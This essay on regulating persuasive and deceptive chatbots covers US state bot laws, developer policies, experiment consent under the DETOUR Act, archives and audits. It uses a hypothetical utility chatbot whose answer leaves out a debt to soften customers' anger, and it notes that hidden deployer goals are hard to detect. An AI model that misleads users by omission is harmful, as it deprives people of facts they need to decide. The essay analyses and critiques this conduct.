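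California's 2018 bot law applies only if someone uses a bot online with intent to mislead people about its artificial identity. Their purpose must also be to knowingly deceive people about the content of the messages in order to influence a purchase or a vote. A campaign whose bot calls itself Sam and gives accurate answers has probably not broken the law. A bill to make every bot identify itself would have removed those conditions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). Another committee held the bill back in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

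On 28 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, a law on customer-service chatbots (full text in GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). A business with more than $500 million in annual revenue must not present its chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed in 2026.

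California's chamber of commerce (CalChamber, 2026) opposed an earlier draft because of the "massive costs" of human support. The benefit for a customer with a billing question is uncertain, since a human agent might know about the debt or might read out the same approved paragraph as the chatbot.

California regulates companion chatbots more strictly, and these rules might apply to characters like Meta's. A 2025 law lets injured users sue the operator, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). A law signed in 2026 restricts advertising targeted at children who use these chatbots.

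New Jersey's rule on bots in sales and elections is broader than California's. Since 2020, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) has required anyone who uses an online bot there to sell or advertise merchandise, or to seek support for a candidate, to disclose the bot at the outset, whatever their intent. It isn't clear whether the law covers phone texts as online communication.

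A pending bill, A4729, would fill part of that gap. It covers chatbots that give voters election information, such as polling hours, or describe a candidate's record and policies. Penalties would be $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for later ones. The bill went to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 11 May 2026, the latest step listed in LegiList's *A 4729* (2026). Another bill, A4730, would require businesses to disclose AI that could pass for a human. Customers who lost money because of a violation could sue for three times their loss, according to O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026).

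Disclosing the use of AI is easy, and it lets people who dislike talking to machines act on that preference. But it does little to limit the AI's influence. The participants in the experiments on political chatbots knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations still changed their minds.

### What AI developers let campaigns do

A deployer that rents a model also has to follow the developer's rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had banned campaign content in general, but relaxed its policy in September 2025 to allow political writing and research. It still prohibited deceptive uses and the targeting of voters.

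Developers can change such policies at any time and can enforce them only against misuse they notice. A request to shorten a text about school funding looks harmless, and the developer may never learn that the text did best in a test among undecided voters. A campaign can also avoid these policies by running another developer's downloadable model on its own computers, though that model's licence may also restrict its use.

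### Version B under these rules

The table compares version B with a false statement that the whole increase pays for new pipes. It treats the utility as if it operated in each of these places.

| Rule | Version B | The false statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Very unlikely to apply, for lack of significant harm | Unlikely to apply, for the same reason |
| AI Act, transparency | Satisfied if customers know it is a chatbot | The same |
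| GDPR | Limits the use of chats, not the wording | Largely the same |
| EU political advertising rules | Apply only if the message is designed to sway a vote or a political or regulatory decision | The same |
| American deception law | Applies if the omission is material | Stronger case, but the claim must still be material |
| California's 2026 chatbot law | Doesn't cover the content of answers | The same |
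| New Jersey's bot law | Requires only disclosure, and only for sales or elections | The same |

California's new chatbot law might not apply to the utility. It exempts water services that comply with the state regulator's rules, and it covers only private businesses, which would exclude a city-owned utility.

Version B is most at risk under deception law, where the result depends on whether customers could act on the missing reason. If the price is final and they have no other supplier, the utility can argue that knowing about the debt would not change their choices. The argument is weaker if customers are deciding whether to sign up for a fixed tariff. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive raises a similar question, because it prohibits a business from omitting information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision about a purchase or payment.

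The timing could matter too. Suppose the regulator invites comments before it approves the 12% rise, and the utility uses version B during those weeks to discourage objections. In the EU, the chatbot's answer might then count as political advertising, because the utility would be trying to influence a regulatory process. The same sentence about pipes would carry much less legal risk a month after the decision.

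Even where a rule applies, someone has to discover the omission. A customer who complains can show the regulator version B, but not version A or the scores that led the utility to drop it. None of the bot-disclosure laws would require the utility to keep those records.

### Consent for experiments on users

Some proposals would regulate the testing as well as the message. The background to these proposals is an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 people from 11 to 18 January 2012. Software hid some posts containing positive words from some users' news feeds, and some posts containing negative words from others'. Control groups had posts hidden at random. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

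When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by only about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by less than half that amount. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, which were just as small. A company would probably care more that people wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts. The researchers described the study as one of the tests Facebook continually ran to make the feed more relevant and engaging.

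Critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics of the experiment, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its review rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

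American senators responded to such practices with the DETOUR Act, which Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced in several versions. Congress never passed it, and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023) lists the 2023 bill as defunct. Two versions differ on which tests need consent:

| | 2021 bill | 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that need consent | Any behavioural or psychological experiment on users | Only those designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions |
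| Who must comply | Online services with more than 100 million users in a month | The same |
| Reports | At least every 90 days, to the users involved and to the public | The same |
| Review | A board that can reject an experiment | The same |

The 2021 version of the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* would have covered most A/B tests of a large chatbot's answers. The 2023 version would have covered the Facebook study but perhaps not a test of which answers make people return. The sponsors' announcement, *Warner, Fischer Lead Bipartisan Reintroduction of Legislation to Ban Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2023), obscures this difference by describing the consent rule as covering "behavioral experiments" in general.

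Neither version would have covered the utility, which has far fewer than 100 million users. If one had, the utility could have argued that comparing two explanations of a customer's bill is not an attempt to manipulate emotions. A critic could reply that the utility tested version B because it wanted customers to be less angry.

#### The case against requiring consent

When the bill first appeared, AdExchanger's *A new bill could make it illegal for online platforms to exploit* pointed out that the consent rule could affect ordinary product testing. The burden on a smaller organisation would be heavy. If only 20% of customers agreed to take part, the utility's 15-week test of thumbs-up ratings would take 75 weeks, and its results would reflect only customers who agree to experiments.

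The objection in principle to requiring consent is that the utility is allowed to send version B to every customer without asking, so it seems odd to make it ask before sending version B to half of them. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes a related finding by Meyer and colleagues, who call it the "A/B illusion". People may object to an experiment that compares two policies even though they would accept either one for everyone.

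Researchers disagree about how general the aversion to experiments is. Mazar and colleagues repeated the original study, ran six variations, and concluded that the aversion is neither generalisable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the direct repetition reproduced the effect perfectly and that the six variations changed the original scenarios in several ways.

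The objection is convincing when a test compares two honest answers, but weaker when one version may mislead people, because the problem is then the message itself, and consent to "research on our service" would not fix it. The overview of health communication recommends that researchers who test possibly deceptive strategies get consent, or explain the experiment to participants afterwards if telling them in advance would spoil it. The utility could do the latter at little cost by sending everyone who read version B a short message about the debt.

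The DETOUR Act's review board may have been a better idea than its consent rule. The company would choose the members, but it would have to tell the FTC their names, pay and conflicts of interest, and explain how the board could veto research. The board could approve hundreds of harmless wording tests at once and spend its time on the few that remove a fact from a message.

### Archives, published metrics and audits

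Public archives would let outsiders see how an organisation's messages change. The EU's regulation on political advertising already provides for a public repository of online political advertisements. A similar archive for chatbots could not contain real conversations, because they reveal too much about the people in them. Each month, a deployer could instead publish its system prompts and the chatbot's answers to a fixed set of questions. If "Why did my bill go up?" were on the list, outsiders would see the debt disappear from the answer in the month the utility switched to version B.

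A company's own record can have gaps, as the incomplete history of Grok's prompts showed. An archive would therefore be more reliable if someone outside the company asked the monthly questions and stored the answers.

In the United States, a law that forces people to publish information can conflict with free speech. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court sided with newspapers against a Maryland law that required websites to publish details of the political advertisements they carried. The court distinguished this law from disclosure rules for campaigns. A law that made campaigns archive their own chatbots' messages would therefore probably have a better chance in court, although campaigns could still argue that it discourages political speech.

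Another proposal is to make deployers disclose what they optimise. The DETOUR Act would have required something close to this, public reports on covered experiments meant to increase engagement or turn users into customers. Companies can object that their metrics are trade secrets, but a general description such as "we test for daily return visits" reveals little to competitors. The bigger problem is that the description can sound harmless. The utility could truthfully report that it chooses the answers customers find most helpful. It would reveal more by publishing how its other measures changed, for example that approval rose from 60% to 70% while the share of customers who knew about the debt fell from 60% to 30%.

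#### Who checks the record

Outside auditors could examine the private records that an archive leaves out. In 2026 Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for AI auditing in California, according to CIO Dive. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a commission to write auditing standards, with minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced ones for safety beyond legal compliance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, CalMatters reports.

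Version B might well pass an audit that checks only whether the utility obeys the law. To catch it, a stricter standard could require the auditor to ask the chatbot whether repairs are the only reason, survey some customers, and compare the current answer with the variants that the utility rejected. The auditor would need the utility's internal records for this, because a deployer's hidden goal can be hard to detect from conversations alone, as Jiang and colleagues found.

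A large lab can afford an audit more easily than a town's water company can. Lawmakers often exempt small organisations by setting thresholds, such as $500 million in revenue or 100 million users, but a small utility's customers can be misled just as easily and often have no other supplier. Putting some of the duties on vendors would be cheaper. A company like Intercom runs chatbots for many deployers, so it could build one system that stores every variant and its scores, pay for one audit, and spread the cost among its clients. Each client would still have to decide which facts its chatbot must include.
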